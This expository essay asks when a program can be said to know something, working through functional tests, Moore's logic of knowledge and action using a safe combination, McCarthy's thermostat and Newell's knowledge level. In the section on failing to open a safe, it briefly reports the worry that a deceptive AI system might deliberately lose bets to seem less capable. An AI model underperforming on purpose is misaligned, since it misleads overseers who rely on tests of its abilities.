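# What it means for a program to know something: the test of whether it can use the information

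## What the question is and the terms it needs

People often describe computer programs as knowing things. A navigation app knows where the phone is, a spam filter knows which senders the user has blocked, a chatbot knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One way to make such claims testable is to tie them to use. On this view a program knows a piece of information if it can use the information to get something done, much as a person shows that they know the combination of a safe by opening it. Philosophers call accounts of this sort functional, because they turn on what a state does within a system. (Whether a knower must also be aware of anything is a separate question.)

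Researchers disagree about whether programs literally know things, as people often say they do. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. Most people in both groups accepted that something non-human could know things, though that question also covered animals.

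A text file that lists the world's capital cities does not seem to know any of them. Yet most people would say that an app that answers questions from the same unchanged file knows the capitals. Resch (2021), in *A minimally conscious program*, approached this puzzle in steps. It is quite easy to define a program that remembers, meaning one that stores information and later retrieves it, and only slightly harder to define one that learns, meaning one that alters its behaviour in response to earlier inputs. Resch then asked what else a program would need before it knew something.

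### Storing, carrying, retrieving and acting

An address book stores a phone number because somebody wrote the number down in a form that a reader can recover later. A system carries whatever information an observer who understands it could work out from its state, whether or not the system can use that information. A tree, for example, carries information about its age in its rings. Nobody wrote the age there and the tree doesn't use it, but a botanist can work it out from the wood. A library terminal retrieves information when a visitor types a title and the shelf number appears. A navigation app acts on information when it receives a report that a bridge is closed and sends the driver another way. If the app showed the closure on its map but still directed the driver over the bridge, it would have retrieved the information without acting on it.

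Of these, carrying has an exact measure, which information theorists call mutual information:

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

Here X is the fact in question, S is the state of the system, and H (entropy) is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine something. Suppose a set of keys is equally likely to hang on any of eight hooks, arranged in two rows of four. Finding the right hook takes three questions. If the contents of a camera's memory determine the exact hook, the memory carries three bits of information about the keys. If they determine only the row, it carries one bit. By this measure, any microscopic traces that light from the keys leaves on the opposite wall also carry some information about the hook, though nobody thinks the wall knows where the keys are.

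The same problem arises in less exotic cases. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, compares go-karts under computer control. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the turn ahead and plans its steering. Another drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then makes a small correction, while a recorder saves all its sensor readings to a hard drive. The recording kart carries more information about the track than the planning kart, but the recordings don't help it drive. To tell the two apart, Flint imagines freezing the world just as a kart enters a right turn and swapping in a left turn. The planning kart then handles the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally, because it has partly committed to going right. The other kart bumps and corrects exactly as it would have anyway. Flint proposes treating the size of the drop in performance as a measure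 of how much the kart had come to know. The drop reflects whether the driving depends on the information, which a count of bits does not.

### Justified true belief

Philosophers have mostly started from the traditional analysis of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out. On this analysis, a person knows that P if and only if P is true, the person believes that P, and the person is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, such as a confident but groundless belief that a coin will land tails that turns out to be right. Almost all epistemologists now think the three conditions are not enough. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a counterexample in which thirsty travellers see a mirage of water, walk to the spot, and happen to find water there under a rock. Some philosophers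 also recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that needs only true belief. For example, a teacher who wants to find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria counts the ones who answer "Vienna" without asking for their grounds.

Truth carries over to programs without much difficulty. Belief is harder. Fierro and colleagues try out two definitions for language models. On the looser one, a model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. On the stricter one, it must also believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that conflicts with it. They then questioned a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about platypuses. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do lay eggs. So the model fails the stricter definition. It passes a more forgiving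 one on which a belief only has to lead to correct predictions most of the time on relevant matters. (Plenty of people hold the same inconsistent set of opinions about the platypus, which is some reason to doubt the stricter definition.)

Another dispute concerns what a program's beliefs would be about, if it had any. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models learn, throughout their training, to predict tokens, the fragments of words in which they process text, and that any beliefs they have would therefore be about statistical correlations between tokens. On that view, no model has a belief about Berlin. But the inference from what a system learned to do to what its states are about is weak. Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that a system that has to compress the statistics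 of a huge body of text benefits from representing the more abstract structure behind them, and experiments have found such representations in real models. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs but grants them "knowledge-like functional states", and it judges their outputs by whether the system had any warrant for them. By that standard, a model that says a package will arrive on Tuesday, without access to the tracking data, has made an unjustified assertion, whatever its internal states.

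Whether a program's beliefs can be justified depends on what justification requires, which epistemologists still dispute even for people. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) grants that such models may have a kind of "animal knowledge", which is reliable but unreflective, but objects that they have no access to the reasons why what they know is well founded. That standard would disqualify a good deal of human knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people have never tried to justify their belief that five plus five equals ten and would not know how to begin, yet they know it. Process reliabilists count a belief as justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, a standard a pocket calculator would easily meet if it has beliefs. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on states internal to the subject,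 which on one common version must be open to introspection, and it is unclear what evidence would show whether a program meets that standard.

### Knowing that and knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, such as that Ithaca is in New York State, from knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. He argued against the assumption that knowing how always comes down to knowing that. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Ryle's view was that words like "know" and "believe" refer to a person's dispositions, and that talk about someone's mind is talk about what they are able to do.

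One of Ryle's arguments applies to the file in the drawer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces it to a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A student understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too and still cannot draw the conclusion, and the teacher can go on adding truths of the same kind forever. Ryle concluded that "Knowing a rule is knowing how", which a person shows by reasoning in accordance with the rule, not by reciting it. Similarly, a file of axioms and inference rules produces no deductions until some procedure applies the rules, and adding a line to the file that reads "apply the rules" does not change that.

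Ryle's opponents, known as intellectualists, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On a simple version, to know how to swim is to know, of some particular way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a beginner can learn this from an instructor who points at a swimmer, and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually answer that the beginner does not grasp the fact in the right, practical manner. Critics find the notion of a practical manner obscure. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify it with an idea from computing. On her account, a system represents a task practically when it has the task broken down, as in a program, into steps it can execute. If that is right, the two sides are closer than they sound, at least about programs. Both would deny that the beginner knows how to swim in the practical sense, and both would say that part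 of what the beginner lacks is the ability to carry out the steps.

### The functional test

The functional test of knowledge takes Ryle's emphasis on ability and applies it to knowledge of facts. Its general form is that a system knows X if it can use X to succeed at tasks that require X. A task requires X if a system without X would fail at it, barring luck. For example, catching the last train home without waiting at the station requires knowing when it leaves. The definition does not require belief or justification. It requires truth only indirectly, since someone who relies on the wrong departure time will usually miss the train.

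The important word is "can". Flint's own definition came to grief over a sailing ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and which then sinks, so that nobody ever acts on the map. If knowledge had to show up in something the system actually did, there would have been none on board, and Flint found that conclusion too strange to accept. The functional test avoids it, because the crew could have steered by the map on any day before the ship went down. (The map alone could not have steered anything. In a comment on Flint's essay, Charlie Steiner suggested that people count an unread map as knowledge because they expect somebody nearby to be able to read it.)

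The test concerns what a system could do, and its actual behaviour is only a sample of that. The sample can mislead in either direction. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may get several wrong one afternoon because he is distracted or the light is bad, but he still has the ability. They also imagine a program that picks every word at random, whatever its input. This program has some tiny chance of giving any correct answer that a real language model might give, but nobody should credit it with an ability when it does. To find out what a system can do, a tester has to try it on many questions under varied conditions, and even then the conclusion is an inference.

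### Three settings

The test has no definite result until someone specifies three more things: which tasks count, how much help the tester may give, and whether the information explains the success. This report treats these as three settings so that cases are easier to compare. The division is not standard, although Harding and Sharadin discuss something close to each setting in their account of ability.

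A password manager is an app that keeps a user's passwords in an encrypted file and unlocks the file with a single master password. Does the app know the user's bank password?

Whether a password manager can use the password it stores depends on the task. When unlocked, it can fill in the bank's login form every time. A typical app can't work out whether the password contains the name of the user's dog, because it has no function for that, although the file contains everything it would need to know about the password. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, drew attention to this kind of dependence in *Knowing*. When Jack says that Mary knows geometry, Minsky wrote, he indicates that her answers would probably satisfy him on the questions he would be inclined to ask, and a mathematician with harder questions might disagree. The question about the dog is arguably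 unfair, since it also requires the dog's name and an ability to compare strings, but it is hard to know which extra demands to remove. If all of them are removed, the remaining task is to display the password on request, which a plain text file and a program to open it can do.

When the app is locked, it fails at the login form until someone types the master password, so whether it knows the bank password depends on whether the master password is permissible help. Some help only removes an obstacle, like turning up the lights for Kevin, and some supplies the answer, as when the user types the bank password into the form. The master password falls between the two, because it does not reveal the bank password by itself, but the file is close to noise without it. For the related question of where a system ends, Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all the evaluations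 as part of the system and whatever varies as background. By that convention, an app that the tester always examines unlocked includes its master password and knows the bank password, while the same app on a stolen laptop does not. If the tester may add unlimited computing time, enough to try every possible master password, even the encrypted file passes, and the test no longer distinguishes knowing something from merely carrying the information.

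Finally, suppose the app fills in the form and the bank lets the user in. The app may have supplied the right password, or the browser may still have been logged in from the morning and the bank's site ignored the form. Harding and Sharadin give a case with the same structure, in which a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. As an example of the same problem in real evaluations, they cite work on BERT, an earlier language model. BERT scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but largely by using crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

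Their remedy is to vary the input, both in ways that matter to the task and in ways that don't. Only the first kind of change should alter the output. A model that is really adding will give a different answer if 24 replaces 23, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. For the password manager, the tester can edit the bank's entry in the unlocked file and check that the app now types the new string, then change the colour of the bank's page and check that the app still types it. An app that passes both trials is using what it has stored. Harding and Sharadin concede that such trials cannot separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and that for some narrow abilities every change to the input matters. In those cases the tester may have to look inside the system, which is easy enough for a password manager because a programmer with the source code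 can follow the string from the file to the form.

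## Knowing the combination of a safe

Safes came into artificial intelligence research through a problem about planning. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a certain strategy would achieve its goal. Such a program needs axioms about the effects of actions. For a safe that takes a key, their axiom is, in slightly different notation:

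at(p, sf, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, sf) → open(sf, result(p, unlock(k, sf), s))

Here s is a situation, meaning the complete state of the world at an instant, and result(p, σ, s) is the situation that follows when person p carries out action σ in s. So if p has a key that fits the safe and is standing at the safe, then the safe will be open once p has used the key. The axiom doesn't mention anything that p knows. (Someone holding a ring of fifty keys might have doubts about that.)

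### From a key to a combination

The axiom for a combination safe looks as though it should have the same shape, with a combination c in place of the key. But one clause does not carry over. A person can have a key, but if the combination is 34125, it is hard to say what it would mean to have 34125. The axiom doesn't seem to need such a clause anyway, because the safe opens for anybody who turns the dial in accordance with the combination. So McCarthy and Hayes left it out:

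at(p, sf, s) ∧ matches(c, sf) → open(sf, result(p, dial(c, sf), s))

This is true, but a program that planned using only this fact could conclude that anyone standing in front of a safe can open it. Some sequence of wrist movements would open the safe, and almost anyone can make those movements, but most people don't know which ones they are.

McCarthy and Hayes therefore introduced the notion of a feasible strategy, one that a person has the knowledge and ability to carry out. Dialling the combination of the safe may not be feasible for p, who may not know it. Dialling p's own idea of the combination is feasible, since p presumably knows what that is. Saying that p knows the combination then amounts to an equation:

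idea-of-combination(p, sf, s) = combination(sf)

With the equation added, the program can prove that p can open the safe. The equation expresses the lightweight sense of "know", in which p's idea of the combination only has to be correct, so someone who got the right number from a dream would count as knowing it.

The function is clumsy because a program that also reasons about telephone numbers needs a separate function, idea-of-phone-number, and so on for everything else that people can know. A single operator, idea-of, would be more natural, but it leads to a false conclusion in ordinary logic, which lets a reasoner replace any expression with another that stands for the same thing. Suppose John's telephone number is 3217580. If p understands the number 3217580, then p has a correct idea of it, so idea-of(p, 3217580) = 3217580. Replacing the numeral with phone-number(John) on both sides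 implies that p knows John's telephone number, so everyone who understands numbers would know everyone's telephone number.

Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, objected that this notion of feasibility is too weak.

Suppose the combination is 11L-22R-33L. Dialling 11L-22R-33L is feasible for anyone who understands how to dial, and it will open the safe. It seems to follow that anyone who understands how to dial can open this safe, whether or not they know the combination. Excluding the phrase "the combination of the safe" from feasible plans doesn't avoid this conclusion if a plan can contain the number itself.

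Part of the trouble is the word "can". McCarthy and Hayes had defined what one component of a system can do by imagining its output wires cut and asking whether any sequence of signals fed in at the cut would bring about the result. For a person, the answer depends on where the cut is. If it is at the joints, people can jump over buildings, since some motion of the joints would achieve it. They can't if the cut is where nerve signals enter the muscles, though they can all ride unicycles. To conclude that someone can't dial the President's secret telephone number because they don't know it, McCarthy and Hayes had to imagine a cut between an organ of will, which makes decisions, and the main part of the brain, which holds the facts and receives those decisions. They concluded that no single notion of "can" is best.

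### Moore's logic of knowledge and action

Moore's solution uses possible worlds, a device that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had already applied to knowledge. If John does not know whether it is raining in Paris, then for all he knows he might be in a world where it is raining there or in one where it is not. The more he knows, the fewer worlds remain. A course handout from the University at Buffalo (2003) sets out the axioms of Moore's first version, from 1977. The central one is:

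T(w, Know(a, α)) ≡ ∀w′ [K(a, w, w′) ⊃ T(w′, α)]

T(w, α) means that α is true in world w, and K(a, w, w′) means that w′ is possible according to what agent a knows in w. So a knows α if α is true in every world that a cannot rule out. One axiom implies that an agent can never rule out the actual world, so nobody knows anything false. Another implies that people who know something know that they know it. The 1977 version also implied that people who don't know something know that they don't. Moore rejected that principle in the later work, because a person who is confident of a falsehood doesn't know it and is unlikely to realise that they don't.

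Actions fit into the same scheme, because the situation after an action is one more possible world. Res(e, α) is true in a world if event e can occur there and α would hold in every world that could result. With this in place, Moore defined ability:

Can(a, α) holds in w if and only if, for some action c, Know(a, Res(Do(a, c), α)) holds in w.

In words, a person can bring something about if there is some action that the person knows would bring it about. (The University at Buffalo handout points out that English makes the same connection: "can" descends from a Middle English verb meaning to know how.)

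Suppose John is at the safe, and there is a number n that he knows is its combination. The following proof shows that he can open it.

1. By the definition of knowledge, n is the combination in every world that John cannot rule out.
2. One of Moore's axioms is that people know where they are. So John is at the safe in all of these worlds.
3. Anyone at a safe can physically dial a combination on it, so in each of these worlds it is possible for John to dial n.
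4. Dialling a safe's combination leaves it open. Since n is the combination in each of these worlds, dialling n would open the safe in each.
5. John therefore knows that dialling n would open the safe.
6. So there is an action that John knows would open the safe, and by the definition of "can", he can open it.

If John knows only that the safe has some combination, the proof fails at the start. In one world that he can't rule out the combination is 34125, and in another it is 34111. He does know that dialling the combination of this safe would open it, because that is true in every world. But the phrase picks out different wrist movements in different worlds, and no single number opens the safe in all of them. Logicians mark the difference by the order of the operators:

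∃x Know(John, Is-comb-of(x, safe)): there is a number that John knows to be the combination.

Know(John, ∃x Is-comb-of(x, safe)): John knows that some number is the combination.

To open the safe, John must turn the dial to particular positions, and he cannot work these out from the description "the combination of this safe". This also answers the objection about 11L-22R-33L. Dialling that number would open the safe, but a stranger does not know that.

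Moore thought the lesson was general. Earlier planning programs listed preconditions for each action, and a programmer could have added "the agent knows the combination" to the list for dialling. But the programmer would also have needed separate conditions for telephoning someone and for pushing a block to a particular place. Moore's principle covers all these cases. To use an action to achieve a goal, an agent has to know which action it is. Someone who knows how to dial in general, and knows which number to dial and on which safe, knows which action to take. The logic is idealised in that John knows every logical consequence of what he knows. Moore treated this as a plausible assumption to give up when there is evidence against it.

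The definition of "can" also covers cases in which John doesn't know the combination. If he knows that the combination is the only thing written on a certain piece of paper, and both the paper and the safe are in front of him, he can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. He can also open it if all he has is a list of every possible combination. Under another of Moore's axioms, dialling never closes an open safe, so if John tries the whole list, the safe will be open at the end in every world he considers possible, assuming that dialling doesn't change the combination. A test of whether John knows the combination therefore has to limit his attempts and take away the paper.

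### What an open safe is evidence of

Moore described a test as an action whose observable result depends on something unobservable. A chemist dips litmus paper into a solution, sees it turn red, and infers that the solution is acid. The inference works only if the chemist knows how the colour depends on the acidity. Asking someone to open a safe is a test of this kind, but the link between knowing the combination and opening the safe is probabilistic.

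Suppose the combination consists of three settings on a dial with 100 positions. There are 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, combinations, so a stranger has a one in a million chance of opening the safe on the first try. Suppose someone who knows the combination fumbles one time in ten, and the tester starts with even odds that the person knows it. Using Bayes' theorem, the tester multiplies those odds by the ratio of the result's probability if the person knows the combination to its probability if they don't. If the person opens the safe, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.000001, and the odds that they know the combination become 900,000 to 1. If they fail, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.999999, and the odds become about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance.

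| What the tester sees | Chance if the person knows | Chance if the person does not | Resulting probability of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at the first try | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |
| One failure | 0.1 | 0.999999 | 9% |
| Two failures | 0.01 | 0.999998 | 1% |
| A failure, then a success | 0.09 | 0.000001 | 99.999% |
| Opens within 1,000 tries | about 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Opens within 100,000 tries | about 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
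| Opens within 1,000,000 tries | about 1 | 1 | 50% |

The table assumes that fumbles are independent and that a person who is guessing never repeats a number. A single success far outweighs an earlier failure, because people who know the combination sometimes fail but guessers almost never succeed. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of combinations and the starting odds. If the person only had to choose between two keys, one success would raise the probability of knowledge only from 50% to 64%. If only one person in a million knows the combination and the tester picks people at random, a success raises the probability only to about 47%, because we would expect one lucky guess among a million strangers.

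Asking someone to open a safe a second time does little to rule out luck, because a person who guessed right and remembers what they dialled now knows the combination. In one of Moore's worked examples, John learns the combination by trying it. The tester would need a second safe, or would have to ask beforehand what number the person was going to dial and why.

If a person has time to try every combination, opening the safe is no evidence that they knew the right one at the start. At ten seconds a try, all million combinations take about 116 days, and anyone patient enough will succeed. With a limit of one minute, a person can try only six combinations, so opening the safe is strong evidence that they already knew the right one.

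Drilling opens the safe without using the combination, so a tester who sees only the open door could mistake a driller for someone who knew the number. One way to tell them apart is to reset the combination overnight without telling anybody. The person who knew the old combination will now fail, while the driller and the patient searcher will do as well as before. As in Flint's experiment with the go-karts, whoever had committed to a particular fact about the world does worse when that fact changes.

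Failure to open the safe is weak evidence that a person doesn't know the combination if the person might want to fail. A bank manager who is being robbed may dial the wrong number on purpose. If she is certain to do this, she fails whether or not she knows the combination, so the robber learns nothing from her failure. The same worry about AI systems comes up in the comments on *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021). One reader proposed measuring what an agent knows by the bets it would make. Flint replied that a deceptive system might lose money deliberately to seem less capable, and that it would be better to find a definition that let people look directly at the system's internals.

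### Freedom to act on a fact

The bank manager still has something that a stranger lacks, even while she fails. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has proposed a definition of knowledge that captures it. Let E be the set of environments the agent might be in and A the set of actions. A policy is a function from E to A, which assigns an action to each environment, and P is the set of policies that the agent could carry out. A fact is a function φ from E to a set F of possible answers. Now choose a policy c(f) from P for each answer f, and combine them into one conditional policy:

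p_c(e) = c(φ(e))(e)

This policy checks which answer is true in the environment e and then follows the policy for that answer. The agent knows the fact if P contains every conditional policy built this way, which means the agent can make its behaviour depend on the fact.

A toy safe has three possible combinations, 1, 2 and 3, and a person can dial any one of them. A policy specifies which number to dial for each combination, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. Someone who knows the combination can adopt any of them. Someone with no information about it can adopt only the three constant policies: always dial 1, always dial 2, or always dial 3. Combining these three into "dial 1 if the combination is 1, dial 2 if it is 2, dial 3 if it is 3" gives the policy that always opens the safe. The person with no information cannot adopt this policy, and so does not know the combination.

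Eight of the 27 policies never open the safe, whatever the combination. None of the eight is constant, because always dialling the same number opens the safe for one of the three combinations. So only someone with information about the combination can be sure of dialling a wrong number, and when the bank manager reliably fails to open the safe, she is using what she knows.

An agent with partial knowledge, who knows only whether the combination is 1, must do the same thing when it is 2 as when it is 3, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 policies. A reader of Flint's essay similarly described information as the lifting of a constraint. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two compositions of iron has to treat them alike, and a note identifying them lets him treat them differently. Moore's logic also includes a version of this idea in one of the 1977 axioms in the University at Buffalo handout, under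 which an agent can carry out "if α, do c, otherwise do c′" only if the agent knows whether α is true.

Oddly, the definition implies that an agent can lose knowledge by gaining options. Suppose an agent has time to find out whether the combination is 1 or whether it is 2, but not both. This agent has 15 policies to choose from, including all 9 available to an agent who already knows whether the combination is 1. Yet by the definition it does not know whether the combination is 1, because some of the conditional policies would require both pieces of information. The definition also implies that an agent with at least two constant policies can never know its own action, although people often seem to know what they are about to do. If the agent did know its action, it could adopt the policy of dialling 2 whenever it dials 1, and dialling 1 otherwise, which is contradictory.

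### Knowledge that nobody uses

A woman who memorises the combination and then loses all power of movement still knows it, though she cannot open the safe. Moore's logic allows for this because it defines knowledge by the possible worlds she can rule out, and refers to action only in its definition of "can".

Garrabrant's definition does worse. Her only policy is to do nothing, so any conditional policy built from it is the same policy. She therefore satisfies the definition for the combination, and also for next week's winning lottery numbers and every other fact. The definition could also require the agent to have policies that behave differently depending on the answer, but that is no better, because she would then know nothing at all.

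A defender of the functional test can answer that an ability may survive while something blocks its use. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, because it would break if someone unwrapped it and dropped it. Similarly, if a friend read out digits and the woman blinked at the right ones, the friend could open the safe. The friend's help only lets her use a combination she already knows, since a stranger given the same help couldn't identify the right digits.

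Flint's example of a ship that sinks with its map unused can be answered in the same way. Flint used it against the last of four physical definitions of accumulating knowledge, all of which Rohin Shah summarised in a comment on Flint's opening essay. The first definition, resemblance between a map and the territory, fails because a map stored as zeros and ones looks nothing like a coast. The second, mutual information, fails because even a wall has plenty of it. The third counts only information in digital states, and it fails because a video camera that records constantly would then know more than a person.

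One could reply that the ship might have survived, and the crew would then have used the map. Flint anticipated this and changed the story so that the ship is sailing, unawares, into a storm that will certainly destroy it. If "could" means what might still happen given everything about the situation, the crew could never have used the map. But the storm is not part of the crew's knowledge, just as the foam is not part of the glass. Without the storm, the same crew with the same map would steer by it. Flint also has a practical reason for wanting a definition of knowledge to pick out information that is ready for action, whether or not any action follows. Someone who discovers that a robot vacuum cleaner has built a detailed model of human psychology has reason to switch it off before it acts on the model.

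The reply has limits, because nobody has said exactly how much a tester may change. One reader who tried to work out a definition along these lines suggested that the map contains accessible knowledge if a small change, such as moving it onto the ship, would lead the navigator to use it. The reader then noticed that a navigator on the other side of the world, with no interest in this coast, would need different goals before using the map. Changing someone's goals is a large change, though it does not seem to add any information. The amount of work left for the navigator can also vary. The same reader imagined a disk with 10,000 hours of video taken from ships. A navigator could eventually work out the coastline from it, but watching it all would take more than a year without sleep, and until then the navigator would have little to steer by.

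A memory stick that holds the combination but lies unread in a drawer is a harder case for anyone who wants to say that the stick itself knows something. Removing obstacles does not help, because the stick has no actions of its own and does nothing with the number until a person plugs it into a computer. It does store the information, which is enough to explain why a burglar would want to steal it. An owner who knows what is on the stick is better off than a stranger, because by Moore's definition she can open the safe by reading the file and dialling. But she does not yet know the combination, because as far as she knows it could be any of a million numbers. If she forgets what the stick contains, she loses even that ability, although the stick has not changed.

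### Knowing how to open it

Moore's definition explains an agent's ability by its factual knowledge that a particular action would work. In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued for a similar view of knowing how, against Ryle. They began with the grammar of "know", which takes a question when we say that people know where the safe is, who owns it, what its combination is or how to open it. Knowing what the combination is means knowing the answer, which is a fact about some number. Stanley and Williamson saw no reason to treat "how" differently, so they concluded that knowing how to open the safe is knowing a fact about some way of opening it, a view called intellectualism.

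Their full account adds a clause. As *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some contextually relevant way of riding such that she knows that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation". The beginner at the swimming pool lacked this practical way of grasping a fact. The account closely resembles Moore's, since both say that there is some one thing the person knows to be the way, and both need to rule out knowing it under a useless description.

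Ryle had argued that any such view leads to a regress. People can consider a proposition well or badly, so if acting intelligently always required considering a proposition first, considering that one would require considering another, and nobody could ever begin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanley and Williamson replied that only intentional actions draw on knowing how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a person who trips does not. Considering a proposition need not be intentional, so the regress can stop there. For example, a driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it.

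The practical mode of presentation has proved harder to defend. Stanley later tried to do without it by saying that a person who knows how to swim knows a way they could swim in their present physical condition, not merely after training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and correctly learns that this is how she is able to swim, but she would still drown. She seems to be missing the practical mode of presentation, but *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick 2015) argues that even adding it does not adequately solve the problem of how knowing a fact could be enough for knowing how.

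Stanley and Williamson also deny that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it. Their example is a ski instructor who knows how to perform a difficult stunt but can't perform it herself. If they are right, failing to do something is weak evidence that a person lacks either knowledge of facts or knowledge of how to do it. Their opponents would say that the instructor knows how the stunt is done, which is different from knowing how to do it.

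Knowing a safe's combination is easy to confuse with knowing how to work the dial, because most people who have the combination can also work the dial. Someone who has never learned that L and R stand for left and right turns could know that the combination is 11L-22R-33L and still fail every trial in the table. A tester could check whether she knows the combination by asking her to tell it to someone else and letting that person turn the dial.

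## A thermostat said to believe that the room is cold

We can't ask a thermostat what it knows, so we can credit it with knowledge only on the basis of what it does and how it works inside. Philosophers use the word "ascription" for saying, from outside, that a system knows, believes or wants something. Ten years after the work on safes, McCarthy (1979) asked in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* when it is right to ascribe these states to a machine. He began with the thermostat because it is simple enough for us to see exactly what the ascription involves.

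The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. He also saw no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", a phrase from the language of the person describing it.

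### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

For McCarthy, an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps somebody understand the machine, predict it or repair it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat was legitimate but hardly useful, since people can understand a thermostat perfectly well without doing so. (He admitted that he defended the claim partly to provoke those who thought all such talk was sloppy.)

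McCarthy doubted that any one formula could pick out the beliefs of every machine. He proposed judging a whole scheme of ascription at once, where a scheme specifies which sentences the machine believes in each state. In a good scheme, the beliefs are mostly consistent and include some of their own obvious consequences. They change for sensible reasons, such as a new observation or an inference. The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals, and it believes what it asserts unless it has a goal that involves lying. If two schemes account for the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a good scheme ascribes no beliefs to a stone that just lies there. The scheme for the thermostat does well by these standards because the thermostat's beliefs never conflict, come from measurements, and lead to actions that serve its goal.

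Ascribing beliefs to systems becomes more useful as they get harder to follow. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house overheated, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. Similarly, if a shared computer won't run someone's program, a technician can ask whether the system believes the user has run out of computing time, and can often check this without knowing much about the code.

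McCarthy also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this would help whoever came to fix it. The functional test can give the same result, since reconnecting the wires removes an obstacle without giving the thermostat any information about the temperature, much as a friend could help the paralysed woman open the safe.

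### Newell's knowledge level

The fullest account of knowledge along these lines came from Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence research. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) started from the fact that engineers can describe the same computer in terms of voltages, bits or the symbols in a program, and at each level can mostly ignore the levels below. He proposed one more level, above the program, at which the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge. A single law governs the agent's behaviour at this level, which Newell called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that an action would lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

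Moore's logic derives what agents can do from what they know. Newell worked in the opposite direction and defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. For example, if a man who wants coffee goes straight to the blue tin, an observer can explain this by ascribing to him the knowledge that the coffee is in it. The definition depends only on what knowledge does, so it doesn't require the man's brain to contain a sentence about a tin.

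The principle needs additions to handle more complicated choices. If several actions lead to a goal, the agent counts them all as acceptable, and if it has two goals, it prefers an action that serves both. Suppose that routes 1, 2 and 3 lead to the office and routes 2 and 4 pass a bakery. Someone who knows this and wants both to buy bread and to get to work will take route 2. We can predict this without knowing how the person works it out. Newell compared the principle to Fermat's principle in optics, which predicts that a light ray will take the quickest path, without describing any mechanism.

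Bits and symbols are structures in a machine's memory, but Newell argued that knowledge corresponds to a data structure together with the processes that use it. His example was a chess position. A short file can record where all the pieces are, but a good player can use it to answer an endless series of questions, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it could if the bishop moved. No finite list contains all the answers, so the player has to work them out as needed. Similarly, Minsky wrote in *Mental Models* that a book contains knowledge but does not know what is written in it.

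Newell thought programmers already talked this way. When they say that a program did something because it knew K, they mean that a structure in the program holds K and helped select the action in pursuit of a goal. When they say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of processing with its current procedures and data would lead it to avoid the draw. If a programmer rearranges the procedures and the program then succeeds, Newell would suspect that the programmer had added knowledge, so his view allows a tester to give only limited help.

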